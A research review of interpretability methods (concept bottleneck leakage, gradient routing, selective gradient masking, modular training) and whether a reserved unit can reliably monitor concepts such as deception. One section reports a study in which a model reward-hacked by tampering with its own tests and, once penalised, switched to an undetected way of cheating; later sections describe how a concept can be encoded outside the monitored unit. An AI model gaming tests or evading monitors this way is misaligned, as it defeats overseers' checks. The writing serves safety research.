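A concept's score can encode information unrelated to that concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, and this raises the score of the label "male".

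### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues compare how much each score reveals about the label with how much the true concept reveals:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Concepts-task leakage is averaged over all concepts. In the bird example, the label has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The encoder's score carries all of it and the true concept carries 1 bit, so the result is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. A second measure, interconcept leakage, rises when the score for one concept contains extra information about another.

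Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models that were about equally accurate on both concepts and labels. They then gave each head the true concepts in place of the encoder's scores. The last column shows how far its accuracy fell below that of a head trained on the true concepts:

| Dataset | Model | Concepts right | Labels right | Shortfall with true concepts |
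|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | Probabilities as scores | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Synthetic table | Unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Flat shapes | λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes | λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3D shapes | λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D shapes | λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

Both models in the last pair were perfect by the usual measures, but one model's head predicted only about a third of the labels correctly when given correct concepts. The leakage scores identified the worse model in all three pairs. Across eight datasets, six of them variants of three synthetic ones, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for images of skin lesions, the only medical data.

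The same experiments point to four causes of leakage: a small λ, scores that can hold more than a yes or a no, an incomplete list of concepts, and a head that is too simple for the task. Removing concepts from the list raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The list is normally incomplete for a concept such as harmfulness, because nobody has written down everything that makes a request harmful.

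A model can have a low leakage score even if it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four architectures, with one training run each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so training didn't push extra information into them.

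*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports two tests. The first, which should catch such a bypass, shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from information outside the labels. The second replaces a model's concept scores with the true values, which should not reduce accuracy if the head uses the concepts' meanings. With the true values, accuracy rose for the paper's own model, a hard bottleneck and one other design. It fell sharply for LF-CBM, which takes its concept scores from a pretrained model instead of human labels. Part of that fall may be due to scale, since such scores need not run from 0 to 1.

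### What it costs to stop the leak

The obvious way to prevent leakage is to round the concept scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. Rounding them reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts.

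When the concepts are informative but incomplete, a head that uses only their true values is less accurate. After Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, heads trained on the true values of the rest reached only 66% to 84% accuracy, compared with about 100% for the full lists. Rounding may also not prevent all leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat hard concepts with independent training as free of leakage by construction, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which hard concepts irrelevant to the task still passed information to the head. This could happen, for example, if the encoder's mistakes about an irrelevant concept fall mostly on one species and a head trained on its predictions learns to use those mistakes.

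A side channel recovers the lost accuracy by giving the head some extra, unnamed numbers. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) reports that such models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, whatever the list of concepts. However, the prediction may bypass the concepts entirely. To measure this, Debot and Marra replace the side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. Penalizing disagreement between the two predictions during training makes models rely more on their concepts.

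A model can rely on its side channel even when the concepts determine the label. For example, the concepts "wing bar" and "eye ring" determine the label "has exactly one of wing bar and eye ring", but no linear head can compute it from them. The side channel then has to do the missing computation, and the user sees two correct concepts that don't explain the answer.

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a pair of vectors instead of a number. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results on the 200 bird species in which these models were about as accurate when trained with up to 90% of the concepts removed, so the named concepts can't have contributed much to their accuracy.

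### Sending gradients to chosen units

A bottleneck needs a label for every concept on every example. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, needs labels only for the concept of interest, and not on every example. In ordinary training, a unit receives the sum of the gradients from all examples. Gradient routing removes chosen terms from that sum by applying a mask m to a layer's activations h:

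h′ = m h + (1 − m) stop(h)

Here stop(h) has the same value as h, so h′ always equals h and the network's output doesn't change. But stop(h) lets no gradient through, so an example trains the unit and the layers below it as usual where m is 1, and sends no gradient back through the unit where m is 0.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Theirs compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the top 16 and digits 5–9 to the bottom 16, and added two penalties, one on the size of the activations and one on correlation between the halves. To see what the bottom half contained, they trained a fresh decoder to rebuild every digit from that half alone, without letting this decoder influence the encoding. Low error means that the information is there:

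| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, and no images of 0–4 at all | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first row shows the intended result. At an error of 0.32, the fresh decoder drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Routing produced this result only when combined with the penalties. Without them, the bottom half either encoded both groups or, in the second row, was useless for both.

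The last row suggests why. That network never saw a digit from 0 to 4, yet its encoding was good enough to rebuild them. Digits consist of similar strokes, so units that describe a 9 well also describe a 4. Blocking the gradients from 4s doesn't stop those units from responding to 4s. The penalty on activations does, because it can push those activations towards zero on an image of a 4, where no reconstruction gradient reaches the bottom half to oppose it.

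Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it requires heavy penalties and a specific setup. The same approach split the classes in a 100-class image classifier, but accuracy fell significantly.

### Reserved units in language models

Cloud and colleagues reserved one coordinate of the running total that passes between layers for "California" in a language model with 303 million parameters. During training, they blocked the gradient to every other coordinate in layers 6 to 18 whenever the next word was "California". Adding a number to the reserved coordinate after training made the model write about California.

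The coordinate also aligned with "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although none of those words had been routed. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a reserved unit helps with some examples, it also reduces the error on related ones, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same thing. Absorption helps a developer whose labels are incomplete. But it is a problem for someone reading an explanation, because the unit has a meaning that nobody chose and that is broader than its label, perhaps "western or southern US places".

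In the next experiment, Cloud and colleagues removed a concept from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed the words typical of these tree stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. Leaving the tree stories out of the training data worked best when all of them were labelled. When some were unlabelled, routing removed more of the concept than leaving out the labelled ones did.

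The model's predictions on other stories also got worse. When asked to continue a story about a big oak tree, it produced broken sentences. A model trained without any tree stories wrote more fluently, but in one of its stories the oak was a character called Bob who went shopping for thread, which suggests that it had not learned what an oak is.

A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they mattered even more for ordinary text than for virology. After a short repair on web text and some retraining on two virology examples, the loss was 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text, so the repaired model had lost mostly virology. But a monitor would have to read the neurons before the repair,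 when they also served many other purposes.

### When some of the data are mislabelled

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the concept. Text labelled as belonging to the concept updates only the reserved weights. Text that clearly doesn't belong to it trains the network with the reserved weights switched off. All other text updates the whole network as usual.

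Researchers tested the effect of missing labels on a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could update the whole network. After they removed the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

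The paper calls this ratio leakage too, although it concerns training data rather than concept scores. The ratio stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish stories unlabelled. It is 100% by definition for a model trained on filtered data, because every Spanish story that the filter misses trains the weights that remain. The ratio fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

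Spanish is an easy concept to isolate, since it has its own vocabulary. Biology is harder, and Shilov and colleagues tried to remove it from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each result they worked out how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well:

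- On biology, 99% less with masking and 95% to 96% less with the filters.
- On the neighbouring subjects, 38% less with masking, 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one.
- On other topics, about 5% less with masking. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one here, because they had spent the saved compute on these topics.

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter did, while keeping much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Restoring biology knowledge to the ordinary level took 350 steps of further training, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 steps after a method that edits a finished model.

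One result in the appendix matters more for monitoring than any of these. Even before the reserved weights were removed, the model had an 85% compute penalty on biology. Those weights had kept biology out of the rest of the network without learning it well themselves. That is acceptable if the reserved unit will be deleted, but it makes the unit a poor one to read for monitoring. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights cut the penalty to 30%, but removal became less complete, at 88% instead of 99%.

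Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, make this trade-off adjustable. Their models have a common core and one small removable module per subject, and a subject's text updates the core with an adjustable probability. Raising this probability makes the model more competent in the subject but confines the subject less strictly to its module. With a well-chosen probability, removing a module worked about as well as data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

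### Reserving a place for cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Reward hacking is closer to the main concerns of oversight than languages or school subjects are. The main task was an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return its solution together with the test that checks it, so it could cheat by tampering with the test. The monitor caught only one way of cheating, swapping the test for one that always passes.

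When the researchers penalised answers that the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating in that way but learned to delete a check from the test, which it did in about 26% of answers. They then tried routing instead of a penalty. They added two sets of neurons to an 8-billion-parameter model and let flagged answers update only one set. With both sets in place, the model cheated openly in up to 38% of answers. After they deleted the set that flagged answers had updated, cheating fell to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly was 16 percentage points higher than before training. A control without routing still cheated in 22% of answers.

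This is a good result for removal, but weaker evidence that undetected cheating had moved into the reserved neurons. The model never started using the undetected kinds in this task, presumably because the detected kind already earned the full reward. Some of the smaller test environments provide stronger evidence, since undetected cheating continued there throughout training and deleting the reserved neurons still reduced it.

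Ward and colleagues describe two ways the method fails. Honest answers also update the removable neurons, so removing those neurons can also remove useful skills. The model can also keep cheating after the removal, if what those neurons learn from the detected kind of cheating doesn't carry over to other kinds.

Ward and colleagues are also cautious about absorption. Shilov and colleagues had found that Spanish text mostly produced gradients in the reserved weights even without a mask, as absorption predicts. Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in exploratory tests. The difference may come from the concepts, since Spanish shares few words with English, whereas cheating on a coding task takes most of the same skills as solving it.

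### Penalties that encourage separate parts

Some researchers change the penalty on the weights instead of the labels or gradients. The usual penalties stay the same if two neurons in a layer swap places, so nothing encourages related neurons to group together. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training to change this. In a simple version, every neuron gets a position in space, and the loss includes

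λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

where d_ij is the distance between neurons i and j and w_ij is the weight that connects them. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 costs as much as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1. Training then favours short connections and tends to produce visible clusters.

The method revealed the structure of many simple tasks, such as formulas made of smaller formulas. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the suspicion that modularity "only helps visualize small networks". *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended distance penalties to reinforcement learning and added ways to find the resulting modules and identify what each one does. The benefit it cites from earlier work is again a clearer picture of the network. Such a picture shows which neurons work together, but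 a cluster of neurons can still respond to several unrelated things. Béna and Goodman showed in small networks that a modular structure doesn't guarantee specialised functions.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines whether modules that are invisible in single neurons appear after an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the layer's coordinates. If they do, as the title states, some of the structure that these penalties produce may also exist without them, in directions that nobody had examined. The penalties would still be useful because they would save researchers from searching for those directions.

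None of these penalties specifies a concept. In the digit experiment, the penalties on activation size and correlation did not encode which digits belonged together, and without routing, both groups were equally readable from the bottom half. The more precise results come from designs that also use suitable tasks, such as Gutheil and colleagues' groups, in which only one unit can be active. No one has yet shown that a modularity penalty alone yields a readable unit for a concept such as deception.

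### The concept can also be somewhere else

All of these methods control what happens in the reserved unit, and a developer usually wants to conclude something about the rest of the network. The objection to that conclusion goes like this:

1. Evidence for the concept reaches units outside the reserved one, because the whole network receives the input.
2. Other training examples reward information from which those units could work out the concept.
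3. The method does not suppress that information outside the reserved unit.
4. So a second encoding of the concept can form there.
5. Later layers can use the second encoding to produce the output.
6. So the network can act on the concept while the reserved unit is inactive or missing.

Premise 1 holds for gradient routing, which does not change the forward pass. It holds only partly for selective masking, which switches off the reserved units for some of the text while the rest of the model still processes all of it.

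Premise 2 depends on the concept, and the evidence for it is strong. The autoencoder trained without any 4s could still encode one. Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories without any about deadlines, and it still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does 65% of the way through training. Deception looks like a bad case, because a model has to keep track of who is lying to predict the next line of a crime novel, and no developer would label every novel. A set of tasks can reveal a concept when some mixture of the tasks depends on it, but training then also favors encoding the concept in unreserved units.

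The methods differ most on premise 3. The penalties in the digit experiment suppressed the unwanted information, which is why that split was clean. Selective masking can instead encourage it, because whenever the network trains with the reserved part switched off, the rest has to supply everything the text requires, including any biology in a history article.

Step 4 is only the claim that a second encoding can form. Absorption helps prevent this, and the low leakage in the Spanish experiment shows that absorption can work well. But ordinary language models often hold the same concept in several places. Removing a French neuron from the largest model Gurnee and colleagues studied hardly affected the model's French.

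Premise 5 fails for a strict bottleneck, where the head receives only the concepts. Information can't bypass the named units, so joint training pushes it into them. The resulting problem is leakage, in which a unit encodes more than its named concept, rather than the concept being encoded outside its unit. Adding a side channel makes premise 5 true again.

If a unit reserved for deception becomes active, that can still be good evidence of deception. But the conclusion means that an inactive unit is no longer useful evidence that deception is absent, and an auditor who wants to clear a model relies on that evidence.

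### Looking for the second copy

Training fresh decoders, as in the digit experiment, is the right kind of test. For a language model with a reserved deception unit, a researcher would freeze the model, set the unit to zero and train a new probe to detect deception from the remaining activations. The examples should separate deceiving from discussing deception, so that the probe doesn't learn to detect the topic instead.

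The probe's accuracy means little by itself. The remaining activations still describe the text, so a powerful enough probe could infer from them whether someone is lying, even if the model never inferred this itself. A very simple probe might miss an encoding that later layers can use. The probe's accuracy is more informative when compared with that of the same probe on a model trained in the same way but without the reserved unit. If the accuracies are equal, training has copied the concept into the reserved unit without removing it from the other activations. In the digit experiment, the fresh decoder's error on digits 0–4 was 0.32 with routing and 0.13 with the same penalties but no routing, so routing had kept most of the information about those digits out of the bottom half.

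A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test whether it does, the researcher can shift the activations along the probe's direction, with the reserved unit held at zero, and count how many deceptive answers become honest. The researcher also has to test shifts of the same size in random directions, as in Luikham's experiment.

A more direct test for a monitor borrows from Ward and colleagues' design. The researcher trains a model that can cheat in several known ways, routes only some of them to the reserved neurons and deliberately leaves one unlabelled. After training, the researcher collects answers in which the model cheats in the unlabelled way and checks whether the reserved neurons are active. If they are inactive, the model has learned that kind of cheating outside the reserved neurons.
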